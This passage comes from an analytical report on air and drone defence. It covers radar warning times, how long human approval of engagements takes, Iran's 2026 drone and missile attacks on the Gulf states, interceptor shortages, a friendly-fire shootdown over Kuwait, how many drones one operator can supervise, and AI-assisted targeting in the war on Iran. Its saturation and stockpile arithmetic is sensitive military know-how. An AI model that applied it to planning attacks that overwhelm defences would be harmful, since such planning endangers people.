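| Radar height | Horizon for a target at 50 m | Warning of the drone | Warning of the cruise missile |
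|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 42 km | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 m (a hill or tower) | 70 km | 23 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 9,000 m (an aircraft) | 420 km | 2 hours 17 minutes | 29 minutes |

Raising the radar from 10 m to 100 m gives the crew two more minutes against the cruise missile, far more than the five seconds they could save by skipping approval. The extra warning time that comes with height also makes radar aircraft valuable targets. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists an E-3 Sentry, an American radar aircraft, that reportedly took "a direct hit" at an air base in Saudi Arabia.

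Decision time is shorter than warning time. Suppose a missile battery can hit targets up to 10 km away and must destroy them before they come within 1 km. The drone is in view for about ten and a half minutes before it comes within range, and the battery then has 176 seconds to shoot. The cruise missile is in view for just over two minutes before it comes within range, and the battery then has 37 seconds.

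### What approval costs

Suppose the battery engages one target at a time and takes ten seconds for each. All the targets arrive together, and a person has to approve each engagement after the target comes within range.

| Approval time per target | Drones engaged | Cruise missiles engaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 3 |
| 5 seconds | 11 | 2 |
| 20 seconds | 5 | 1 |

Waiting five seconds for human approval reduces the battery's capacity by about a third. A group of 15 drones would saturate it only if that approval were required. So the argument that people are too slow is strong in this case.

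That argument loses its force if the battery has few missiles. With eight missiles and one shot per target, the battery can engage eight drones even if a person spends five seconds approving each one. Approval reduces that number only if it takes more than 12 seconds per drone. If the crew fires two missiles at each drone in case one misses, the battery can engage only four, and a person could spend 34 seconds on each without reducing that number.

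The result also depends on the person waiting until targets are within range before approving them. The drones are in view for ten and a half minutes before that, so at five seconds each, one person could approve about 125 of them before the battery could fire at the first. The battery would then shoot as quickly as if no approval were needed. For the faster cruise missiles, there is time to approve 26. How early the crew can identify a target therefore matters more than how quickly someone approves it. The crew can decide at 40 km if a radar track and the lack of a friendly signal are enough, but if someone must first recognise the drone on camera, approval uses up time when the battery could be shooting.

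In general, the number of targets that a battery can engage is the smallest of these:

- the number it has detected and identified in time
- the time available for shooting, divided by the seconds per shot plus the seconds per approval
- the number of interceptors ready to fire, divided by the number fired at each target

A longer attack gives the defender more time but no more interceptors. If the drones arrive evenly over an hour, the same battery has time to engage about 250 of them with a five-second approval for each, but it would run out of missiles long before it had engaged that many.

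### Iran's attacks on the Gulf states

The largest recent test of these limits began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. Most of the weapons fired at the Gulf were one-way attack drones of the Shahed family. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* describes large waves meant to saturate defences and use up expensive interceptors. It does not report any drones exchanging information in flight, so on this evidence the waves were mass attacks rather than swarms.

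CSIS counted 1,206 strikes on 1 March, 867 by drones and 339 by missiles, then between 190 and 392 a day until 8 March. Drones made up 71% of the total. A "strike" here is a weapon the defenders recorded, and they shot most of them down. CSIS interpreted the numbers as a huge opening wave followed by a sharp drop.

The figure of 1,206 for 1 March is almost certainly a running total for 28 February and 1 March. On the evening of 1 March, the defence ministry of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) reported 541 drones and 167 missiles since the attacks began, according to the Times of Oman's *UAE air defence intercepts 152 ballistic missiles, over 500 drones* (2026). Kuwait's total was 283 drones and 97 ballistic missiles, according to Gulf Times' *Kuwaiti Defence Ministry announces detection of 97 ballistic missiles, 283 drones*. These two totals account for 1,088 of the 1,206, and both include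 28 February.

The weekly figures support this. CSIS gives 1,422 drones and 246 missiles against the UAE for 1 to 8 March. TPS-IL's *UAE Thwarts Most Iranian Missiles and Drones, Casualties Include Foreign Nationals* (2026) reports that the ministry gave the same numbers for the period since 28 February. Iran's opening attacks therefore averaged about 600 weapons a day over two days. The daily number still dropped on 2 March, but by much less than CSIS describes.

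The UAE published running totals often enough to calculate daily counts for most days. *Gulf militaries claim air-defence success* (Binnie, 2026) gives the ministry's count for 28 February, and subtracting each total from the next gives the other counts.

| Date | Missiles detected | Drones detected | Drones not intercepted | Share not intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 137 | 209 | 14 | 6.7% |
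| 1 March | 30 | 332 | 21 | 6.3% |
| 2 March | 15 | 148 | 9 | 6.1% |
| 3–7 March (five days) | 47 | 616 | 32 | 5.2% |
| 8 March | 17 | 117 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 9 March | 15 | 18 | 1 | 5.6% |

These figures give little sign that the UAE's defences were saturated. If the number of drones had overwhelmed the crews, a larger share should have got through on the busiest days. The share barely changed between 1 and 2 March, although the number of drones fell by more than half. It was lower on 8 March, at 3.4%, but that figure is based on only four drones getting through.

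At five seconds each, one person would have needed about half an hour to approve an engagement for every weapon the UAE detected on 1 March. But a daily total doesn't show short peaks. If a third of that day's weapons had arrived within ten minutes, the same person would have spent all ten approving engagements, with no time to think about a difficult case. In practice, many crews must have shared the work.

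All of this relies on official figures, and a government under attack wants its defences to look good. The UAE did admit that 21 drones struck civilian targets on 1 March, whereas Russia claimed a perfect defence at Khmeimim.

A defence can do well by these numbers and still suffer badly. On 1 March an Iranian drone attack killed six American soldiers at an operations centre in the Kuwaiti port of Shuaiba. An attacker that keeps sending drones can get some through without being faster than the defender. If it sends 300 against a defence that stops 94% of them, it can expect 18 to get through.

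The drone attacks on the UAE soon became smaller. Khaleej Times' *UAE air defences intercept 12 missiles, 17 drones; total injuries reach 117* (2026) reported only 18 drones on 9 March. The average for the rest of the month was about 24 a day, based on Janes' total for 31 March. Ballistic missile attacks continued at about eight missiles a day. *Ballistic missile attacks on UAE remain steady* (Binnie, 2026) reported no apparent reduction in launches since the third day of the war. Drones made up 92% of the weapons the UAE detected on 1 March, but only 74% of those it engaged between 10 and 31 March.

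The mix of drones and missiles also varied between countries. CSIS found that drones made up about 85% of the strikes on the UAE and Saudi Arabia, while missiles made up 68% of those on Qatar. Its figure of 49% missiles for Kuwait looks too high, because missiles made up about a third of Kuwait's own totals on both 3 March (Arab Times, *Kuwaiti Forces Intercept 178 Missiles, 384 Drones Amid Ongoing Attacks*, 2026) and 29 March (Aletihad, *Kuwait air defences dealt with 14 hostile ballistic missiles, 12 drones*).

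By June the Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 ballistic missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). The attacks continued less regularly into the autumn. On 18 November Iran attacked Kuwait for the first time since September, and Bahrain reported its third interception of the week, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Gulf tensions escalate after US strikes Iranian island* (2026).

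### The interceptors ran low

The mix of weapons in an attack matters because stopping ballistic missiles requires the scarcest interceptors. The main ones are Patriot and THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles at greater heights than Patriot. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park of CSIS wrote that there are no good alternatives to these two. US Navy ships carry missiles that could intercept ballistic missiles, but the ships are generally too far away.

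Small Wars Journal (2026) estimates that the United States used between 1,060 and 1,430 of its 2,330 newest-model Patriot interceptors in the first 39 days of the war, or 27 to 37 a day. Lockheed Martin was making about 600 a year, or fewer than two a day, and plans to reach 2,000 a year by 2030. Each one costs $3.9 million and takes about three and a half years to deliver.

By late July the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its pre-war stock, according to CSIS estimates in Stars and Stripes (2026). It had 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors, down from 452. The Gulf states also fired their own interceptors. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed that those states had used 800 Patriots in three days, more than Ukraine had fired in four years, but later admitted that the numbers covered only certain types, according to *$6m fireworks* (2026).

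The UAE had shot down 1,342 drones by 8 March. Firing one Patriot at each would have cost $5.2 billion and used up more than half of the American pre-war stock. The defenders must have destroyed most of the drones with cheaper weapons, though the ministry's totals aren't broken down by weapon.

Park judged the defence largely successful, with high interception rates and no reduction in American operations, although some attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases. But he and his colleague Mark Cancian warned that low stocks might force the defenders "to take more risks with interceptions". A crew might fire one interceptor at a missile instead of two, or none if the missile seems likely to land in the sea. Of the 238 missiles fired at the UAE by 8 March, 15 landed in the sea.

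Shooting faster doesn't relieve a shortage like this. A system that fired without waiting for a person could make it worse, unless it judged better than the crew which missiles to ignore. Software can help a lot with that judgement by predicting where each missile will land, and a person can still decide whether to fire.

### Three American fighters over Kuwait

In the campaign's worst known identification error, an ally shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first official American account, gives the time as 11:03 pm on 1 March on the US east coast, which was 7:03 am on 2 March in Kuwait.

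Kuwait's defence ministry first announced that it had "confronted a number of hostile aerial targets" around dawn. It then said that "several" American military aircraft had crashed and that rescuers had recovered the crews, according to Janes. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot down the F-15Es by mistake during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM did not specify in its statement whether the shots came from the ground or from another aircraft.

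On 3 March, people familiar with the incident said they suspected that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down the US F-15s, and that fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* said the general consensus was that a Patriot battery was responsible, and went on to discuss the Patriot's software.

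The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed American official said that one F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the F-15Es. A second official told the newspaper that this happened soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace.

Two other pieces of evidence fit an attack by a fighter at close range. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested the aircraft were hit from behind, probably by heat-seeking missiles with small warheads. Videos that appear to show the engagement, filmed from the street under a bright blue sky, also circulated online. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* reported that the latest video appeared genuine but was unconfirmed.

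In June three men who claimed to be Iranian pilots said on state television that they had flown two F-5 fighters below 50 feet and in radio silence to bomb Camp Buehring, a US Army base in northern Kuwait. They said the raid had so confused the Kuwaitis that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down F-15s on their way to Iran (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*).

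Some of this is plausible. CENTCOM's first statement mentioned Iranian aircraft separately from drones. A radar 10 m above the ground could first detect a jet flying at 50 feet when it was 29 km away, which gives just under two minutes' warning at an assumed 900 km/h. But the men said their raid took place on the second day of the war, and the F-15Es fell on the third by Kuwaiti time, though the men may have been using the American date. The press had also reported the detail about a single fighter three months earlier, so the men could have taken it from there, and their account does not confirm it. Binnie still called that detail uncorroborated.

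CENTCOM said in March that it was investigating, but no result is public. When the Congressional Research Service updated its list of aircraft losses on 5 October, it still cited only the March statement for these three aircraft. A Kuwaiti fighter probably shot them down, but it remains unknown why its pilot took them for enemies.

CSIS thinks the incident shows how hard it is to track a sky full of drones. That may partly explain it, but Kuwait had been through heavier attacks. It recorded 283 drones in the first two days of the war and about 100 more by the time it announced its total on 3 March. The crews were probably tense after the deaths at Shuaiba the day before. The public totals do not show how many drones were in the air at 7 am.

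The former fighter pilot said identification normally takes two steps. The pilot sends a radio signal to the other aircraft's transponder, which should return a friendly code. If no code comes back, the pilot flies close enough to look. It isn't clear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on. But the former pilot said a missing code was no reason to shoot at aircraft that showed no hostile intent, and that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury revealed about air and missile defense* blames the allies' unconnected pictures of the sky. A shared picture might well have prevented the mistake, but nobody can be sure without the investigation.

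If the reports are right, a person decided to fire at each of the three aircraft, so human approval did not prevent the mistake. But nothing suggests that the F-15Es were about to attack, so the pilot could have waited. A machine with the same incomplete or wrong information might have fired sooner.

American forces have made similar mistakes with no ally involved. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz, just after Iranian forces had launched several drones and missiles in the area. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding that the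 cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Pressure may have contributed to both mistakes, but investigators traced the Gettysburg's mistake to problems that began well before the crew had to decide whether to fire.

### Russia's raids and Ukraine's cheap interceptors

Russia's mass raids on Ukraine are about as intense as Iran's opening attacks, but Ukraine has had to defend itself for years. Russia launched more than 850 Shahed-type drones between 12 am on 14 October 2026 and 9 am the next day, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Bombards Ukraine With Over 850 Shahed Drones in Relentless Day-and-Night Attack*. That averages about 26 an hour over 33 hours. The drones came in waves, and Zelenskyy said the sky was not clear for a single hour.

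He said Ukraine shot down some of the drones and there were dozens of hits, but gave no interception rate. If "dozens" means between 24 and 99, roughly 3% to 12% of the drones hit something. This range is too wide to compare Ukraine's defences with the UAE's.

Ukraine cannot afford to stop such raids with Patriots, so it has turned to interceptor drones, small aircraft that chase and destroy attack drones. The interceptors cost $2,000 to $4,000 each. Citing Ukrainian officials, CSIS reports that the country made more than 100,000 in 2025, with deliveries reaching nearly 950 a day that December. It also reports, from the same officials, that more than 60% succeed in combat.

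A rough calculation shows how much difference the price makes. Suppose each interceptor has a 60% chance of success, and the defenders send another whenever one fails, up to three per target. Against 850 drones the result would be:

| Round | Interceptors sent | Attack drones left |
|---|---|---|
| First | 850 | 340 |
| Second | 340 | 136 |
| Third | 136 | 54 |

The defenders would use 1,326 interceptors costing $2.7 million to $5.3 million in total, about the price of a single Patriot missile. At the December 2025 rate, Ukraine would receive about 1,300 more during the 33-hour raid, so interceptors would no longer be the main shortage, at least on average.

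The real result would probably be worse. Bad weather or jamming can make several attempts fail for the same reason, so a second interceptor may have less than a 60% chance after the first has missed. The interceptors must also be near the drones' route, so those stocked in Kyiv can't protect Dnipro.

Trained operators become more important as interceptors get cheaper. CSIS attributes Ukraine's success partly to having large numbers of them in specialised units. If each attempt kept a crew busy for 15 minutes, ten crews could in theory handle the average of 40 attempts an hour. Ukraine would need many times that number, because the drones come in waves and nobody knows which towns they will pass. A five-second decision to attack takes less than 1% of those 15 minutes, so software that lets one crew guide several interceptors would save far more time than removing that decision.

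Ukraine also makes its crews more effective by telling them early where to look. Its Delta software combines reports from radar, microphones, cameras and other sources into one picture, and helps commanders assign targets. Microphones can detect a drone that is still below a radar's horizon. CSIS recommends that the United States build similar networks, and suggests putting more AI on interceptors so that they can recognise targets and divide them among themselves. People could still decide what to attack under both recommendations.

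### Which limit came first?

In none of these cases does the public evidence show that approval time was what the defenders ran out of.

| Case | Most likely limit | What instant approval would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Abqaiq, 2019 | Detection | Little, unless a radar had found the drones |
| Drones against the UAE, 2026 | Unclear, but the losses did not rise with numbers | Probably little |
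| Ballistic missiles against the Gulf states, 2026 | Interceptors | Nothing, or a faster loss of stocks |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Identification | Possibly an even earlier mistake |
| Raid on Ukraine, October 2026 | Probably crews and interceptors in the right places | Probably little |

The evidence for the UAE and Ukraine is the weakest. Neither country has published a minute-by-minute record of when crews detected each drone, asked for permission to fire, and fired. Some drones may have got through while a crew waited for permission, and daily totals would not show this.

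Human approval is most likely to be the limit when many targets appear close to a crew with plenty of ammunition. Operation Spiderweb nearly created those conditions. Suppose 30 quadcopters take off 2 km from an airfield and fly at 20 m/s. They arrive in 100 seconds, and one person who spends five seconds on each can approve only 20 shots. A second person could approve the other ten. An order given that morning could also approve them in advance, as long as none of the base's own quadcopters were flying.

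## How many drones can one person supervise?

One person can probably supervise five to ten drones that each need individual attention, and more than a hundred if a single command can direct a whole group. Both figures come from exercises and simulations without a real enemy. They also mostly concern keeping vehicles moving rather than judging what the vehicles have found.

### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle "fan-out." In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long each intervention takes.

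fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose each drone can fly for 90 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and each instruction takes ten seconds to give. After instructing the first drone, the operator has 90 seconds to instruct the others, which is enough for nine more. The fan-out is ten, and the operator has no time left for anything else.

This is a best case, because it assumes the drones need help one after another. If jamming affects all ten at once, the last one waits 90 seconds. Interventions also tend to take longer as the number of drones grows. The operator has to choose which drone to help, work out what is happening to it, plan what it should do, and turn the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich thought that working out each robot's situation was probably the biggest limit on fan-out. If interventions take 15 seconds instead of ten, fan-out falls to seven.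 If the surroundings are also more difficult and the drones need help every 45 seconds, it falls to four.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested six experienced drone pilots with fleets of three sizes. Each pilot wore a headset that showed a miniature 3D city. Simulated drones inspected five buildings on their own for seven minutes, and the pilot stepped in when a drone lost its GPS signal or came close to a collision. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display, and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

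| Drones | Awareness of drone status (out of 1) | Awareness of mission progress (out of 1) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 32.1 | 482 |

The pilots got more done with 15 drones but knew less about what each one was doing. Most of that loss of awareness had already occurred at ten drones. The lower output per drone at 15 is harder to interpret, because the buildings had only 532 points to inspect. If each point counted once, 15 drones could not have averaged more than 35.5 points each, however good the pilot was.

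The fan-out formula gave 10.6 drones for this task. Xu and colleagues treat that as an upper bound and consider five to ten more realistic, since real drones have delayed signals and poorer video. One pilot called five comfortable and said he would fly 15 only in a simulator. Another said that with a large fleet he focused on keeping the drones safe and had little capacity left to improve the plan. Six people are too few to establish a precise limit, and the task was a routine inspection. Still, the result is close to the eight to twelve robots that earlier research found.

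### One command for many drones

To supervise far more than ten drones, an operator has to command groups instead of steering each vehicle. Suppose one ten-second command sends 20 drones to search a street, and the group then needs nothing for 90 seconds. The operator can still handle only ten units, but each unit is now a group, so the total is 200 drones. Software chooses the routes, avoids collisions and assigns each drone its buildings.

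This works only while few drones need individual help. If each of the 200 needs ten seconds of help once every half hour, a request arrives every nine seconds on average. The operator can't keep up with the requests, let alone give new commands to the groups. Making drones better at solving their own problems therefore increases fan-out as much as giving the operator a better way to command them.

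### The OFFSET exercise

The largest field test of this approach was OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Its sixth and final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Two teams took part, and one measured its commanders' workload. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

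The vehicles were small quadcopters and ground rovers that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The commander worked in a room with no view of them and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed their positions on a model of the town. The team planned each mission in phases beforehand, and the commander triggered each phase when it seemed right. The commander could also order a tactic, such as examining the outside of a building. A central program then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, roboticist Julie Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

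Printed tags around the town represented enemies, explosives, civilians and pieces of intelligence. Some tags could disable a vehicle by Bluetooth, and it then had to return to a "medic" before continuing the mission. A drone with a low battery could hand its task to another, so the vehicles depended on each other to some extent, but the central program assigned much of the work.

The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On 16 November, with visitors watching, one commander had 91 real vehicles available and deployed 74 in the first 35 minutes. The team later added 30 simulated vehicles, which brought the number deployed to 103. These totals are cumulative, and fewer vehicles were active at any one moment. Two days later the team deployed 110 vehicles, but two commanders shared the work.

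### Measuring the commander's workload

Two commanders took turns over the 12 shifts that produced data. Four of these shifts took place in a hotel conference room because of bad weather, and all the vehicles in them were simulated. Each commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and usually a microphone. A meter measured the noise in the room, though it kept failing. Every five seconds, software used these data to estimate the mental, physical, listening and speaking parts of the commander's workload.

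The team could not measure the visual part because an eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so they used an average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. The software then combined the parts into a score from 0 to 100 and classed scores of 60 or more as overload.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The paper's incorrect figure of 3.2% apparently comes from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

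Yet according to the same paper's abstract, the commander's workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both descriptions are accurate, because there were many crossings but most were short. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. In the first 35 minutes on 16 November, it made up 16.2% of the workload estimates, with the longest spell lasting two minutes and ten seconds. The longest spell in the whole exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, enough time for a drone flying at 50 metres a second to cover almost 13 km. The average of 3.1% therefore understates overload in the busiest periods, which matter most in combat.

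The number of vehicles does not explain these spells of overload well. The longest came on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was struggling to issue orders to 30 simulated vehicles. The shift with the highest share of overload, 9.5%, had only 26 vehicles, all simulated. The other commander took the next shift, also with 26 vehicles, and was never overloaded.

The commanders' comments suggest a better explanation. Both said their work became harder when they could not rely on the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one by one. At one point a commander had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the people standing near the real ones. At another, the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," the commander said. Each problem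 forced the commander back towards handling vehicles individually, where fan-out is low.

The workload estimates are uncertain. Stress raises the heart rate, which the software sometimes misclassified as physical effort. That would exaggerate overload, while the missing visual data could hide it. The team also asked the commanders to rate their own workload about every ten minutes, but these ratings did not always match the estimates. In the 26-vehicle shift with the most overload, the average estimate was the highest of the exercise and the commander's own rating was the lowest. Such ratings can easily miss the busiest moments. On 17 November, a distraction kept the team from collecting the one rating that should have coincided with a high estimate.

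### Who else was working?

Both commanders had helped build the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier might do worse. Other people also helped them by swapping batteries after every 10 to 20 minutes of flight, watching for safety hazards and running the central program. A team leader sometimes told the commander which building to examine. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but their results cover workload and include no score for targets found or missed.

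The second team at Fort Campbell reported one user controlling even more vehicles: 174, with 84 in the air and 90 on the ground (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*). The user drew gestures on a map to order tactics, and the vehicles exchanged data over a mesh network.

That user belonged to a crew with five kinds of job. A commander set the objectives and the plan, and an operator turned the plan into tactics. An engineer watched the network and the vehicles' condition, a field officer organised launches and repairs, and support staff did the physical work. Taranta and colleagues had worked out this division over several exercises, and found that each job was about as much as one person could handle. They expected some of the field jobs to shrink as the hardware improved.

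The figure of one operator for 174 vehicles counts only the person who sent the commands, so it is a misleading guide to how many people an army would need. The Ukrainian unit's reduction from nine people to three is more useful because it counts the whole crew, although the unit was flying only three drones.

### When the number changes suddenly

In combat, the number of drones can change within seconds as some crash and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope with such changes in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They showed 34 people, recruited online, seven-second clips of simulated drones that came in four colours and moved by Reynolds's flocking rules. One drone vanished two to four seconds into each clip, and the viewer then had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

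In the first study, 16 people watched clips of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. These small changes had little effect on accuracy but affected how hard the task felt. Ten drones felt as easy as usual or easier after a clip of eight, and as hard as usual or harder after a clip of 12. Hunt and colleagues call the second effect "workload residue".

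In the second study, 18 people watched between 8 and 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16. Changes of four affected workload much as they had in the first study. People were less accurate after the number rose by eight, and more accurate after it fell by eight, than when they had already been watching a group of the new size. The direction of the change no longer affected how hard the task felt.

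Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change shocks people and resets their sense of effort. Some participants described surprise or panic. The researchers predict this reset in the abstract, but in the introduction they predict that larger jumps will shift workload further from its usual level. The differences disappeared, which fits the first prediction and contradicts the second. The studies did not measure a reset directly, so the idea needs a separate test.

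For an attack, the more important result is that accuracy fell after a jump in numbers. This suggests that an operator may do worst just after a second group appears, even if the same person could normally handle the total. The evidence is thin, however, because the participants had only a short practice session and watched for a missing colour without commanding anything. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could usually report a lost drone automatically, and that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and solving new problems.

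### Supervising drones and judging targets

Nobody in these studies had to decide whether to kill someone. At Fort Campbell, a drone's camera read a printed tag and software looked up its meaning in a table, so the commander never had to tell a soldier from a farmer. Adams and colleagues thought workload might rise if the software misidentified more objects, and expected it to rise if the commander had to check live video. They had tried video in earlier exercises, but the images were poor and the network could not carry much of it.

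The headset also showed only the tags that the software ranked as most relevant, unless the commander asked for all of them. Some filtering is unavoidable with a hundred vehicles. Longo (2026) argues in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly about disaster response, that filtering also shapes what operators can notice. Longo concludes that having a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, because that person must also be able to understand and challenge what the system does.

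Having to judge targets can greatly reduce the number of drones one person can supervise. Suppose each of 100 drones finds a possible target once every ten minutes, and a person needs 20 seconds to study each picture. A new picture would arrive every six seconds, so the work would take more than three people, even if the drones needed no help flying. One person could cover only 30 drones, or 120 if each picture took five seconds.

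The number of drones one person can supervise depends on how quickly they can judge targets without making too many mistakes. Several recent experiments measure parts of this. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) compares how often people correctly identify objects, and how often they raise false alarms, when they have 6, 9, 12 or 15 to classify. The first experiment had 28 participants, but the analysis excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which left 18. The excluded participants may simply not have been paying attention, but if some of them could not keep up, leaving them out would make people look faster than they are.

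In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), participants have much less time, about two and a half seconds, to decide whether an object is a target, and they see 50 objects in each eight-minute block. An AI system gives them advice that is either instant and 78% accurate, or 90% accurate but delayed by 0.9 to 1.6 seconds. Someone who always followed the instant advice would get about 11 of the 50 wrong, compared with five for the delayed advice. But the delayed advice leaves only about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds to consider it, so a person may have little chance to catch those five errors.

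Of these tasks, the one in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) most closely resembles the shooting down of the F-15Es over Kuwait. Participants from the US Military Academy and the general public decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They also get advice, sometimes wrong, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. Comparing how participants respond to the two labels can show whether people trust a machine too much or too little.

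All three designs test judgement separately from supervising vehicles, so a good score in them could not simply be combined with the numbers from Fort Campbell. A commander who is trying to find out why a dozen drones have stopped may not have even five seconds to look at a picture of a possible target. An army could give the two jobs to different people, but it would need more people for each group of drones.

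## Can AI direct an attack across several domains at once?

AI already helps armed forces find targets and plan attacks, and one company has shown software that directs a ground vehicle and drones together. But nobody has publicly shown an AI system running an attack across several domains in combat and changing the plan as the fighting develops. The phrase "AI-orchestrated attack" hides this difference, because people use it for four jobs:

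1. finding targets
2. planning the attack
3. assigning tasks to different systems
4. adjusting the plan during the attack

In a hypothetical attack on a harbour guarded by a radar, software that finds targets would pick the radar out of thousands of satellite images. Planning software would propose a weapon, a route and a time. Software that assigns tasks would order an uncrewed boat to launch its drones and an aircraft to start jamming the radar at the same moment. If the boat sank on the way, software that adjusts the plan would have to detect the loss, work out whether the attack could still succeed, and either reassign the boat's task or call off the attack.

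Orchestration, strictly speaking, means dividing a mission into tasks, assigning them to different systems and timing their actions. Software that only finds targets or drafts plans doesn't orchestrate an attack, however fast it is.

| Job | Best public evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Finding targets | Combat: American forces used AI for this on a large scale against Iran in 2026 |
| Planning | Combat: the same war, and probably Russian raids on Ukraine |
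| Assigning tasks to different kinds of vehicle | A test with a ground vehicle and drones |
| Adjusting the plan during an attack | Combat, but only in small groups of similar drones. Across domains there are only companies' claims and forecasts |

### Maven in the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from satellites, surveillance aircraft and other sources to help commanders choose targets. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the system included Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives this as the total for both countries, while The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning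 in Iran war* attributes roughly 1,000 targets to American forces alone.

Most of what the public knows about Maven's part in this comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post. According to *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026), they said that Maven generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance while the United States was preparing for a possible attack. It also analysed the results after each strike. The Guardian added that Palantir's software recommends weapons, taking into account stock levels and past performance against similar targets. It also uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike, which was the job of the lawyer at General Murray's map table in Afghanistan.

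People still made the decision to attack, at least formally. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that humans still pulled the trigger, and quotes a CENTCOM spokesman telling Bloomberg that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". None of these accounts describes Maven sending orders to a weapon or redirecting one in flight. On this evidence, Maven only found targets and helped with planning.

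It is less clear how much of the pace was due to Maven. The sources say it suggested hundreds of targets, but the attackers hit more than a thousand, and nobody has published how many of those were on Maven's list. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said the opening was twice the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. Planners in 2003 had nothing like Maven, so an opening half as large is possible without it. AI probably had its largest effect on how long preparation takes and how many people it needs. One of the Post's sources said commanders could move from weeks of preparation to decisions in almost real time.

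A thousand strikes in a day also doesn't mean that people made a thousand decisions that day. At least some of the targets were on a list before the war began, so officers could have reviewed them days or weeks earlier. The slower pace afterwards fits this explanation. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 targets after a month, or a little over 400 a day after the first day. The rate would naturally fall once the attackers had used up their prepared list and had to find targets during the war, although they may also have had fewer aircraft or missiles available.

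If each review took 20 minutes, 14 people working at any one time could complete even 1,000 in a day, and the American armed forces already had more than 20,000 Maven users in May 2025. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone actually spent 20 minutes on a target. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

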